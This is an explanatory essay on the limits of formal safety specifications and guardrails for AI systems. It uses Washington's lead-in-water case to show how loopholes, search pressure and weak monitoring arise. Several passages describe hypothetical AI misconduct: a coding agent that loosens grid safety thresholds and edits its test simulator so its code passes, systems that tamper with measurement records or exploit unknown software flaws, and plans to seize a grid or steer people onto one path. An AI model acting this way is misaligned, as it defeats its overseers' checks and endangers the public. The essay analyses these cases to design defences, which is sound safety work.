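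Bengio and colleagues saw both problems in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward caused an explosion. With a very small k, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With a large k, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With intermediate values of k, it performed much like the plain average.

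The paper also explains why data alone may not settle what "harm" means. One theory might be about whether harm occurred and another about whether somebody recorded it. As long as the records are correct, both predict the same data, so even a million observations would not change their relative weights. When the meter first reads 2 while the water is at 6, the evidence favours the wrong theory, because the data are the records. If the theory about real harm gave that reading a 1% chance and the theory about records gave it a 99% chance, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the theory about records. Before this happens, the cautious procedure with a small enough k still keeps both theories, so if the true one counts tampering as harm, the system can avoid the first act of tampering.

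### Withholding an answer when the odds rise

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base a larger safety argument on a design called Scientist AI, whose predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Most texts in the training data are recorded as claims that somebody made, and the predictor must separately estimate the probability that the claim itself is true. People can therefore ask "Is the water above 4 mg/L?" without asking what an operator would say. The predictor is "disinterested" because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world.

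Designers choose a harmful event H and may describe it in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of H if the system releases it and if it abstains. It compares them on the log-odds scale:

rise = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)),

where p is the probability of H with the answer and q is the probability without it. A negative result counts as zero. If the rise is α or more, the system withholds the answer.

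Suppose an answer would raise the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The odds roughly triple, so the log-odds rise by about 1.1, and a guardrail with α = 1 withholds the answer. The log-odds rise by about the same amount when the probability goes from 10% to 25%. The threshold therefore limits how much an answer multiplies the odds, but does not by itself limit the total risk.

Small rises can also accumulate. If each of ten answers raised the log-odds by 0.9, all ten would pass a guardrail with α = 1. Together they could take the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to about 45%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold, A, for the whole period of use, and call a predictor dangerous if the guarded system's answers raise the log-odds of H by more than A in total. The main theorem is

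P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share at a given level of error. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof itself is short and assumes that C is finite and that training cannot produce kinds of predictor that the random starting point excluded. The safety argument needs more:

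- C × R has to be small, although neither number can be computed directly in practice.
- An ideal predictor behind the same guardrail has to keep the total rise within A, which does not follow from checking each answer separately.
- The predictor has to take the intended meaning of H seriously.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a chatbot has to get 100 dangerous replies past the guardrail for each of 100 users. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of all of them occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. Independence is least plausible for an ontology mismatch, because a single misreading of "severe harm" could cause all 10,000 errors.

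Friedl and colleagues say that their impossibility result also applies to systems like Scientist AI. That is consistent with the safety theorem, which bounds a probability and does not promise certainty. Scientist AI must also express its intermediate reasoning as statements whose probabilities affect the final answer, which should make a hidden plan harder to sustain. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the ELK problem, because a network might hold beliefs that it cannot put into words.

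### When nobody has considered the right reading

Suppose H is "people lose control of the city's water supply". Under the predictor's two readings, the AI system either locks the staff out or disobeys an order. The designers meant something broader, which includes the staff still being able to give orders but no longer knowing enough to give sensible ones. Now suppose the system is about to advise the city to dismiss its last trained operators.

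Suppose H has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under every reading if the system abstains. The advice raises this to one half under the intended reading and changes nothing under the others. The guardrail's response then depends on how much weight the predictor gives to the intended reading.

| Weight of the intended reading | Probability of H with the advice | Rise in log-odds | Result if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
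| 10% | about 5% | 6.3 | Withheld |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 1.25 | Withheld |
| 1 in a million | 1.005 in 10,000 | 0.005 | Released |
| Zero | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | Released |

This is an advantage over a single formal definition, because the guardrail will act on the intended reading even if the predictor gives it a low weight. In this example, the weight has to be at least about 1 in 2,900. If it is zero, later evidence cannot raise it, because updating multiplies the existing weights. The 2024 bound has the same limitation, because it requires a prior weight above zero for the true theory.

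The theorem about dangerous predictors would remain valid, but it would bound the probability of the wrong event, because it measures danger by the ideal predictor's probability of H, and that predictor would share the misreading. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data and computation the predictor will not confidently exclude the intended meaning. They suggest testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. Such tests can show whether the predictor follows current usage of a word, but people have never had to decide whether "alive" applies to a recording inside a nanobot's computer.

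Designers could add a catch-all reading, such as "anything else that people would call a catastrophe". The predictor would then have to judge unfamiliar outcomes by human values, which a coarse definition was meant to avoid. If it could not, and treated every unfamiliar outcome as possibly catastrophic, the guardrail would withhold many harmless answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people. They concede that finding an H that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

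## Outcomes the predicate permits but people would reject

Even if every term in Q refers to the right thing in the world, Q may still permit an outcome that people would call a catastrophe. A verifier will not flag such a **loophole**, because a policy that leads to it satisfies the specification. The case for a coarse Q therefore depends on loopholes being absent or too rare for a system to find.

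### Lead in Washington's tap water

Until 2000, Washington, D.C. disinfected its tap water with free chlorine, which reacts with organic matter to form byproducts such as trihalomethanes. New federal rules limited trihalomethanes to an annual average of 80 parts per billion (ppb). On 1 November 2000, the city's supplier switched to chloramine, a compound of chlorine and ammonia that forms fewer byproducts. According to EPA's fact sheet on the case, trihalomethanes fell from a high quarterly average of 84 ppb in 1999 to 46 ppb in 2006.

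But lead in the water rose. EPA's *Elevated Lead in D.C. Drinking Water* (2007) reports test results from about 50 homes per period. The law requires a utility to act if more than 10% of the samples exceed 15 ppb.

| Period | Level that 90% of samples did not exceed | Samples above 15 ppb |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 1999 | 12 ppb | 5% |
| July 2000 to June 2001 | 36 ppb | 17% |
| July 2001 to June 2002 | 75 ppb | 49% |

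About 23,000 homes and other buildings in the city got their water through lead pipes. In the mid-1990s the supplier had raised the chlorine level to control bacteria, which probably turned the mineral scale inside those pipes into lead dioxide, a compound that barely dissolves. After the switch to chloramine, a weaker oxidant, the scale probably changed into forms of lead that dissolve more easily, especially at the low pH of some of the city's water.

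The effects on children took longer to appear. From the second half of 2001, the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 0.5% to almost 5%, according to a study by the engineer Marc Edwards and colleagues described in Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*. The US public health agency CDC found that children in homes with a lead water pipe were more than twice as likely as other children in the city to have had blood lead at or above that level.

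The byproduct limit did not cover lead, so the supplier could meet it and still cause this harm. A separate federal rule did, but it failed to give a prompt warning. Because earlier results had been good, the utility had to test only 50 homes once a year. It then left some samples out of its calculation and reported 8 ppb for the period that included the switch. EPA did not correct the figure to 36 ppb until 2004.

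The same kind of omission has caused trouble elsewhere. *Out of Plumb* (Renner, 2009) describes a housing development in Maine where a new system for removing arsenic raised lead at the tap above 1,000 ppb. In two North Carolina cities, investigators traced lead poisoning in young children to a change in the chemical that utilities used to clear cloudy water.

### Why search makes a gap more dangerous

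The utilities in these cases chose from a handful of standard methods, most of which are harmless in most cities, and nobody was looking for a treatment that met one limit by making something else worse. An AI system that searches through a vast number of policies is more likely to find the rare policy that does well on everything being scored but badly on something that isn't.

Goodhart's law describes the general problem that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. According to Renner, the chair of the Washington utility's board complained that the lead rule and its enforcement had focused on "how to achieve a passing score" instead of on the lead itself.

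Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards few outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes reduce outages but create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

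If people forbid the agent to change the thresholds, it could make the software average the sensor readings over a longer time, so that brief spikes no longer trigger a shutdown. If they forbid that too, it could delay the shutdown command. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of the **nearest unblocked strategy**. After people forbid the strategy with the highest score, the next best one is often a close variant with the same effect. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can patch any particular failure after identifying it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

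### From one in ten thousand to near certainty

A calculation shows how much the method of selection matters. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the plans that satisfy Q is a loophole, and that the loopholes score higher on the system's task than any other plans. The system draws random plans that satisfy Q and chooses one.

| How the system chooses | Chance that it chooses a loophole |
|---|---|
| The first plan drawn | 0.01% |
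| The best of 100 | 1% |
| The best of 1,000 | 9.5% |
| The best of 10,000 | 63% |
| The best of 100,000 | 99.995% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A search through 100,000 plans finds about ten loopholes on average, and finding one is enough for the search to choose a loophole.

A less ambitious system could accept the first plan that is good enough. If 1% of ordinary plans and all loophole plans meet that standard, the chance of a loophole is

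0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%.

This is far safer than taking the best of 100,000, but still a hundred times as risky as taking a plan at random. The risk depends on how demanding the standard is. If only one ordinary plan in a thousand were good enough, the risk would be about 9%.

The risk depends heavily on the assumption that loopholes score highest. If they scored no better than other plans, even the best of 100,000 would carry a risk of only 0.01%. One reason to expect them to score high is that a plan that doesn't protect something people value leaves more money, time and effort for the task.

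Making loopholes rarer stops helping once the search considers enough plans. If one plan in a million exploited a loophole, the best of 100,000 plans would exploit one 9.5% of the time, and the best of ten million would do so almost every time.

### What happens to the things nobody mentions

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modeled a person who values several attributes of the world but gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They proved that if the system keeps raising its score on that objective and the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could still raise its score by taking resources from an omitted attribute. They also gave conditions under which the person's overall welfare falls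 without limit.

The theorem is about maximising an objective, but the same reasoning applies to a system that must satisfy a predicate while doing a task. Suppose a waterworks has ten units of money to divide between reducing byproducts, controlling lead and saving for the city, and the system's task is to save as much as possible.

| Rule | Byproducts | Lead control | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
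| None | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| At least 6 on byproducts | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| At least 6 on byproducts and 2 on lead control | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The predicate protects whatever it mentions. It does nothing for lead until somebody adds lead to it.

Q needs to cover only those of the L attributes whose lowest value would be a catastrophe, which is a much shorter list than everything people value. It can omit attributes such as taste, because people can survive and correct the omission. It is hard to know which attributes to include. Lead was well known to be dangerous, but its link to the choice of disinfectant was easy to miss.

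Trade-offs are also not always as strict as the theorem assumes. In August 2004, Washington's water supplier began adding orthophosphate, which reduces corrosion in the pipes, while continuing to use chloramine. Lead had fallen below the action level by the first full monitoring period afterward. People could meet both limits once they included lead in the problem.

### How much information a safe objective needs

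Marklund and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion under different assumptions. In their model, a designer's true reward function r* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent receives an approximation r̂, learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that scores best on r̂. Performance is catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold V†, which lies between what an agent would get by pursuing an arbitrary objective and what it would get by acting without any information.

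Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that r̂ must contain about r* if the agent is to avoid catastrophic performance:

information in bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the **attainability** of the easiest outcome to reach, meaning the probability that a capable agent aiming at that outcome could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far V† is above u, a number slightly higher than the average reward from pursuing an arbitrary objective:

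D = V† log₂(V†/u) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − u)).

If V† is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the objective must then contain at least four billion bits (500 megabytes) of information about what the designer wants.

Attainability matters so much because the designer has to fix r̂ before anyone knows which outcomes will be possible. If the designer describes only one good outcome and the agent can't reach it, the agent will look for the next best one according to r̂. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the designer needs a list of about a billion safe ones. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, so a list of millions or billions would be far too long to write.

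The result depends on several conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective in advance and never updates it.
- The objective is **consequentialist**, which here means that it scores outcomes and not the actions that led to them.
- The agent finds the best policy for that objective.
- The designer's preferences are statistically independent of what is attainable.
- The true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the true reward of another.

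Under such conditions, the danger comes from an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. Simple or random behaviour can be harmless. For example, a robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over and lie there.

### Does the theorem apply to a predicate?

Using a predicate does not by itself avoid the theorem. A predicate on outcomes is a reward function that equals 1 if the outcome satisfies Q and 0 otherwise. The theorem allows ties, so it covers an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying Q. It also covers an agent that pursues a task with a prohibitive penalty for leaving Q, at least if each policy has only one possible outcome, because the combined objective then scores outcomes just as r̂ does.

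The condition that knowing about one outcome tells you nothing about the others suits a coarse Q much less well. Supporters of a coarse definition expect a few understandable features to separate safe outcomes from catastrophic ones. If they are right, "chlorine at every tap stays at or below 4 mg/L" classifies an enormous number of trajectories without anyone listing them.

Marklund and colleagues extend their theorem to a world in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. Here p is the attainability of a whole group. They doubt that grouping helps much, because they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, if one outcome in a group is unattainable, all the others are too.

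That is plausible for a group of nearly identical computer logs, but not for a group as broad as "everyone is alive and has a say in the future". A capable agent could nearly always reach some member of that group, so p would be close to 1 and the minimum in the example would fall from four billion bits to about four. Four bits might still not be enough, because the theorem gives only a minimum, and the broad group might include unacceptable outcomes. The theorem therefore does not refute premise 2, the claim that Q rules out catastrophe. The disagreement is about whether catastrophes have enough in common for a short definition to cover them.

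Dalrymple's plan also differs from two other conditions in the paper. Q applies to trajectories that include the system's actions, so it can contain a rule such as "never order a dose above 0.3 mg/L", which is not consequentialist in the paper's sense. People can also revise Q each time the shutdown timer ends a run, and Marklund and colleagues see updating the objective as a promising way to reduce the risk.

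### Giving the system less to gain

The fully satisfiable specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues call for remove only the pressure that comes from the specification itself. In the waterworks example, six units fully satisfied the byproduct rule, and the pressure to cut lead control came from the task of saving money. Removing that pressure requires a limit on the task as well, such as "save three units". The system could then put the remaining unit into controlling lead, although nothing would make it do so.

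Jessica Taylor proposed a more systematic version in 2016. Her **quantilizer** chooses at random from the best 1% of plans, for example, instead of taking the best one. This makes no plan more than a hundred times as likely as under random choice, so if 1 in 10,000 random plans exploits a loophole, the quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of choosing such a plan. The guarantee is useful only if these plans are rare, since guaranteeing a risk of at most one in a million would require that no more than one in a hundred million random plans exploit a loophole.

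Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call **Goldilocks' Law**. However few bits the designer can communicate, optimising some objective to a limited degree does better than acting without information. The theorem requires that the best uninformed policies do not always turn out equally well. It does not give a method for finding the right amount of optimisation, and the safe amount may be too small for a difficult task.

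Scoring whole trajectories, another of Dalrymple's remedies, would catch a controller that cuts off a hospital's water for two days and restores it before the final check. It would not have caught the lead in Washington, because the predicate would still leave out lead. The trajectory must also be long enough to include the harm. The rise in children's blood lead that Edwards found began at least eight months after the switch, so a one-week proof would not have covered it.

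Dalrymple also suggests capping the credit the system gets for a plan's probability of success, for example at 98%. Suppose an ordinary plan succeeds with probability 98.5% and a plan that takes over the electricity grid succeeds with 99.9%. Without the cap, the system would choose the takeover. The cap gives both plans the same score, and Dalrymple's penalty for departing from the status quo is then meant to make the system choose the ordinary one. The shutdown timer also helps, because seizing power is useful to the system only if the benefit comes before the run ends.

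The cap fails if no ordinary plan reaches it. With a cap of 98%, the takeover still scores higher if the best ordinary plan succeeds with probability 97%. A 98% cap would also be far too low for the condition "no catastrophe occurs", since a 2% risk in each of 52 weekly runs leaves only a 35% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe. But if the cap is raised to 99.9999% and other people's AI systems have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the system can reach the cap only by preventing that catastrophe, perhaps by controlling those systems. A low cap therefore suits a bounded task, such as supplying clean water. For catastrophe, limiting the risk that the system itself adds avoids the incentive to control other systems.

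Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several safety specifications, because any one of them may be inadequate. If two teams wrote specifications with independent loopholes, and each let through 1 bad plan in 10,000, only one bad plan in a hundred million would pass both. The best of 100,000 plans would then exploit a loophole about 0.1% of the time. But teams trained in the same science tend to overlook the same things, so independence is a strong assumption.

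### Looking for loopholes before deployment

People can also search for loopholes, meaning trajectories that satisfy Q but that they would condemn, and add a condition for each one they find. Checking plans at random is a weak way to do this. If reviewers check 30,000 random plans and find no loopholes, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but at that rate the best of 100,000 plans was almost certain to be a loophole. To reduce the risk that the best plan is a loophole to one in a million, they would have to check about 300 billion plans without finding any.

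Reviewing the plans that the system would choose is much more efficient. In the example, the best of 100,000 plans would nearly always be a loophole. A reviewer could add a condition that excludes it, run the search again and look at the new winner. This can succeed if loopholes fall into a limited number of kinds and each new condition removes a whole kind. If each condition removes only one plan, the search moves to the nearest unblocked strategy each time, and the process takes many rounds.

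If reviewers reject bad plans without changing Q, they become part of the search, which then selects for bad plans that look good. Suppose they recognise 99% of loopholes and work down the ranking until they find a plan they like. Among 100,000 plans there are about ten loopholes at the top, so the chance that one gets past the reviewers is about 10%. Among ten million plans there are about a thousand loopholes, and one almost certainly gets past. Dalrymple avoids this by using people's reactions only to discover missing conditions, and never as a policy's training target.

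A search by the developer can also miss what other people find quickly. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

The most serious limitation is that such a search happens inside the world model. If Washington's engineers had simulated the switch to chloramine in a model of chlorine and its byproducts, every trajectory would have looked fine, because the model would not have contained lead. Adding lead might not have been enough. According to EPA, the conventional understanding behind the lead rule assumed a different kind of scale from the lead dioxide that had probably formed in the city's pipes. A model based on that understanding could easily have missed the effect of changing the disinfectant. People have to compare the model with evidence from outside it, such as samples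 of the pipes, to find such gaps.

### Whether any finite list could be enough

One commenter objects that no finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. He sees ethics as a style of behaviour that people can describe with many theories, perhaps infinitely many, but that no single rule captures. His example is an AI system that automates the economy and then stops maintaining it.

Another commenter replied that such a system might have promised to support people, so stopping would take away something that belonged to them. A condition against breaking promises would then forbid stopping. But this works only if the system made a promise, and a system that looks for the best permitted plan has a reason not to make one.

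The objection is too strong as a claim about all finite lists. A finite rule can forbid infinitely many outcomes, as "chlorine never exceeds 4 mg/L" does. The rule "no AI system ever acts" is also finite and rules out catastrophe, though it is useless. The objection is more persuasive against lists that name dangers one at a time, because they may omit the next danger.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way to make a list less piecemeal. They divide a catastrophe into stages, from a dangerous action, through its spread and failed attempts to stop it, to failed recovery. Blocking a stage that one route needs reduces the risk from that route, but they warn that people must also examine alternative routes and weaknesses that several safeguards share. This suggests writing conditions about stages that many routes share. The condition "people can still stop the process and recover" covers more than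 a ban on one kind of weapon would, including some weapons not yet invented.

A single condition may not be enough, because a condition about stopping an acute disaster would miss a gradual loss of human influence. Nobody has shown that a few such conditions would cover every route to an existential catastrophe, and the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis remains a conjecture on this point.

A list can instead name what a system may change and forbid every other effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that holding the omitted attributes at their current values can prevent the losses in their model. At the waterworks, such a rule would forbid any treatment that changed the amount of lead at the tap, even if nobody had thought about lead. But a verifier could enforce the rule only if the world model included lead. The rule would also forbid the side effects that come with almost everything a useful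 system does.

### Who checks the specification

When proofs were slow and expensive to produce, much of the work in verification went into the proof itself. AI is changing this. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and wants agents to produce proofs on a similar scale. A small program can check each proof, but it doesn't check the specification or the assumptions in the world model, so people still have to trust those.

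When proofs become easier to produce, more systems also depend on these judgements. If 1% of specifications have a serious gap, ten verified systems will probably contain none, but a thousand will contain about ten. Easier proofs also make any given specification more dangerous, because they allow a larger search. In the earlier example, a company that can verify only 100 plans has a 1% chance of choosing a loophole, whereas one that can verify 100,000 is almost certain to choose one.

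Ammann's programme is funding auditing tools that would find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and show people which decisions matter most. AI systems would do part of this work, and Ammann acknowledges that how much they can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. An AI auditor could also miss the same problems as the system that drafted the specification, especially if both came from the same model.

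Developers know their system best, but have an interest in approving it. In Washington, the utility that had to pass the lead test calculated its own result and got it wrong. Regulators were not a sufficient check either. At the request of the utility and the supplier, EPA lowered the minimum pH for the city's water from July 2000, four months before the switch to chloramine, which probably made the lead problem worse. Years later, outside researchers provided some of the strongest evidence linking the water to harm in children, contradicting earlier studies that had found no link.

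An audit needs several kinds of people because some gaps are technical and others concern values. A corrosion specialist might have asked what the new disinfectant would do to the pipes. Residents could not have answered that question, but they are entitled to a say in how much lead is acceptable. Ammann hopes that deliberation will produce specifications close to what the people affected would endorse on reflection. That goal is more ambitious than a bare definition of catastrophe, which was meant to make agreement easier by leaving out most values.

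Auditors also need access to the evidence. In North Carolina, the state health department receives a copy of any utility test that exceeds the lead threshold and follows up with its own samples, even if the city has passed. Ammann adds that a regulator of an AI system needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in use. Some companies will want to keep their designs secret, so the programme is looking for proofs that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive information.

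A coarse Q may be short enough to audit thoroughly, but the assumptions behind it are in the world model, which may be enormous. An audit of the byproduct limit alone would not have revealed what chloramine does to lead pipes. Auditors also have to repeat the audit when circumstances change. After the Washington case, EPA began requiring utilities to get approval, usually from the state, before significantly changing how they treat their water. An AI system that can invent new methods would need review far more often than a waterworks does.

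## Whether useful action remains possible

Forbidding more closes loopholes, but a specification that forbids too much is safe but useless, because the only policy that passes is to do nothing. A coarse Q therefore has to leave useful tasks possible (premise 3), and a verifier also has to be able to check policies against it (premise 5).

### A building site where nobody may die

Suppose an AI system directs 10,000 building workers, and that accidents kill 10 in every 100,000 such workers each year. The expected number of deaths is one. If the accidents are independent, the probability of at least one death in a year is

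1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The system will therefore probably violate the condition "nobody dies", even if it runs the site as well as any human manager or makes the work much safer.

| Reduction in the death rate | Expected deaths a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 99.9999% | 0.000001 | 1 in a million |

If one worker a year dies at a site run by human managers, a system that prevented 90% of the deaths would save about nine lives a decade. A verifier with a risk limit of one in a million would still reject it, and the deaths would continue under the human managers, who face no such test. One commenter on the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues compares this demand for perfection to an imaginary aviation-safety movement in 1905 that refused to risk a single life and opposed any plane that could carry bombs.

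A limit on the number of deaths works better. If one death is expected in a year, the chance of more than ten is about one in 100 million, provided accidents are independent. They are not always independent, since a collapsing tower could kill dozens of people at once. But a definition of catastrophe is meant to cover that kind of event, and the engineers can concentrate on it once the condition tolerates ordinary accidents. If a system directed ten million workers, however, 1,000 deaths a year would be expected, and the total would almost certainly exceed ten. The limit must therefore either grow with the workforce or apply only to the risk that the system adds to a baseline.

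Conditions about probability can be just as restrictive. Kolly and Segerie suggest, for example, that the system should not increase people's probability of dying. Hiring an office worker to build a hospital increases that person's probability of dying, even if the hospital later saves hundreds of patients. The condition therefore forbids the hospital if it applies to each person separately. Applying it to the total across everyone would permit the hospital, but also a reckless building site if enough patients benefited. Kolly and Segerie expect such conditions to conflict most of the time, and propose that the people affected bargain over them.

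### The likeliest failure

When a sceptic raised the danger of paralysis, Dalrymple agreed that the most likely failure of his approach is a system that does nothing, but he considers this a mild failure. If the verifier cannot prove a tight enough bound, the policy is never released from its secure computer, and the result is "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is slang for an AI system rapidly becoming too powerful to control.) This outcome is harmless only if nobody else deploys an unverified system to do the same job.

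Paralysis does not require a badly chosen Q. With a sound model and a correct verifier,

true risk ≤ worst-case risk in the model ≤ bound the verifier can prove.

People can approve the policy only if the upper bound that the verifier proves on its risk is below their limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million and the true risk is one in ten million. If the model allows so many possibilities that its worst-case risk is one in 100,000, and the verifier can prove only that the risk is at most one in 1,000, people have to reject a policy that is ten times safer than they require. To solve this problem, they need a more precise model and a better proof. Rewriting the catastrophe predicate Q would not help.

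### Code with an unknown flaw

A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan asked how the plan would guarantee something as modest as a screen correctly showing which program is running on a computer. An AI system might tamper with the screen by exploiting a **zero-day**, a software flaw that the software's makers do not know about. The commenter wondered whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw.

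A world model may describe a safe program in the same way as one with a hidden flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer. A verifier using that model has to give both programs the same bound. A sound bound must cover the flawed program, so the verifier has to reject the safe one too. A critic of Dalrymple and colleagues concludes that no one could ever run any code if the model cannot distinguish zero-days from safe code. The critic argues that being conservative does not help, because most of the work is in building a model that predicts well, which may take nearly as much intelligence as the AI system has.

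The model could instead use an average, but this could understate the risk because an AI system does not choose programs at random. If one program in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw, a randomly chosen program carries a risk of 0.01%, but a hostile system could choose a flawed program every time.

One proposed answer is to penalise the system during training whenever the model cannot rule out that an action exploits a flaw, which would favour simple actions that are easier to verify. The commenter who raised the problem saw some promise in this approach, because it requires showing only that a particular action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, rather than that a computer has none. But the commenter knew of no formal method that could do this while keeping the system competitive. The person who proposed the answer also accepted that a useless object would be enough if safety were all that mattered,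 and that the penalty conflicts with asking the system to do anything demanding.

Another answer is to prove that the software has no such flaws. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Its verified components included seL4, the small core of an operating system, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much labour that people could verify only small systems, but AI is now doing more of that work. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes how an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

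These advances have weakened the unknown-flaw objection for software since 2023, but they do not remove it, because a proof covers only the kinds of attack that the specification and the hardware model include. The commenter also called computers "easy mode" compared with proving that a sentence will not persuade people in ways they would have rejected beforehand.

### How much the model has to know

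A defender in the same discussion replied that the world model has to predict only the variables in the specification, for the outputs the AI system can produce, so it does not have to be as good at prediction as the system. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the world's climate, and cryptographers can prove properties of a protocol without predicting what its users will do.

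The critic answered that safety variables can depend on almost anything else in the world. A strike, a war or a new chemical may affect whether a city's water stays clean. Predicting only the safety variables could then be as hard as predicting everything. The critic compared this to building a system that predicts only the text of scientific papers, converted to lower case, which would be as hard as building one that predicts all kinds of text.

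The bridge example depends on the engineers choosing a question that isolates the bridge from most of the world. The same can be done for an AI system with a few known outputs. It is much harder for a system whose specification is "no catastrophe", because that condition rules out harm by any route.

The critic also asked how anyone could act while staying cautious across a million possible models. The defender compared the problem to guessing the layout of a random building. Any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. Similarly, a million models can disagree about nearly everything and still agree that a certain dose of chlorine is safe. Caution prevents action only when the models disagree about harm.

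### Dividing the world into cells

A separate problem for premise 5 is that a good model may have too many states to check. Another commenter argued that a verifier must either run out of time and miss some states, or group states and depend on the quality of the grouping.

Dalrymple replied that grouping can give a sound bound in finite time, even for a model with infinitely many states. One method divides the states into cells and gives a range, instead of a single number, for the probability of moving from one cell to another. Suppose one cell covers tanks with between 3 and 4 mg/L of chlorine, and a surge has a 0.1% chance of pushing a tank over the limit if the tank starts at 3 mg/L and a 20% chance if it starts just below 4. The range for the cell is 0.1% to 20%, and the verifier must assume 20% for every tank in the cell.

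Narrower cells give tighter bounds, but the number of combinations to check grows quickly. With ten cells per tank, a network of 20 tanks has 10²⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years.

Dalrymple does not expect existing methods to scale well. He wants AI systems to search for shorter arguments, for example by proving something about each part of a model and combining the results. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022, although proofs about agents trained by trial and error still worked only in simple environments. The prospects for premise 5 have since improved as AI has become better at proofs. But a better prover can only tighten the bound towards the worst case in the model, so it cannot make up for a model that groups safe code with flawed code.

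### Holding the world on one path

A system that passes the verifier and acts can still do harm by controlling too much. Dalrymple's penalty for departures from the status quo is meant to discourage the system from seizing power or changing things unnecessarily, but it can have the opposite effect.

Suppose cleaning a city's water earns 20 points and each unit of departure subtracts one. Clean water changes people's lives in many small ways, because those who would have been ill go to work, travel and meet one another.

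| Plan | Task | Departure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the water and leave people alone | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Clean the water and steer people back to the forecast | 20 | 2 | 18 |

The plan that controls everyone scores highest. This is a form of **lock-in**, in which a system holds the world on one supposedly harmless path. The sceptic who raised the problem of paralysis also raised this danger, and pointed out that the least harmful path under a safety specification may not be a good one, because the specification leaves out most of what makes life good.

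Dalrymple's remedy is to include Knightian uncertainty about human behaviour in the model. If the model cannot predict how people will respond to steering, the worst-case departure under the third plan might be 100 instead of 2, which would lower its score to −80. Doing nothing would then score highest. If the penalty is also reduced to half a point per unit of departure, cleaning the water and leaving people alone scores 5, more than either alternative.

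The remedy can work only if the model puts a bound on how much clean water will change people's lives, but not on the effects of steering people. Otherwise the system will leave the water dirty, for the same reason it would withhold a boil-water notice.

Dalrymple has also suggested comparing the system's results with a filtered forecast. People would forecast the world without the system, keep only the futures in which the task succeeds, and have the system match the distribution of those futures as closely as possible. Suppose eight equally likely futures for the city remain after filtering. A system that supplies clean water receives no penalty if it leaves all eight equally likely, and a penalty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, if it forces the city into one of them.

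The sceptic called this "a two-edged sword", because people also want some things that the specification does not mention. If the filtered forecast includes a 10% chance of a famine elsewhere, a system that prevents it incurs a penalty of about 0.15 bits. That is much smaller than the penalty for locking in one future, but it still discourages preventing the famine. A coarse specification cannot reward such benefits because it does not list them.

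**Path-specific objectives** remove the incentive more directly. They score each plan as if chosen variables had kept their status quo values. If people's daily lives were among those variables, both ways of cleaning the water would score 18, so steering people would not raise the score. But if the cheapest treatment caused a panic, the system would have no reason to avoid that treatment unless another condition ruled it out.

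### Measuring impact

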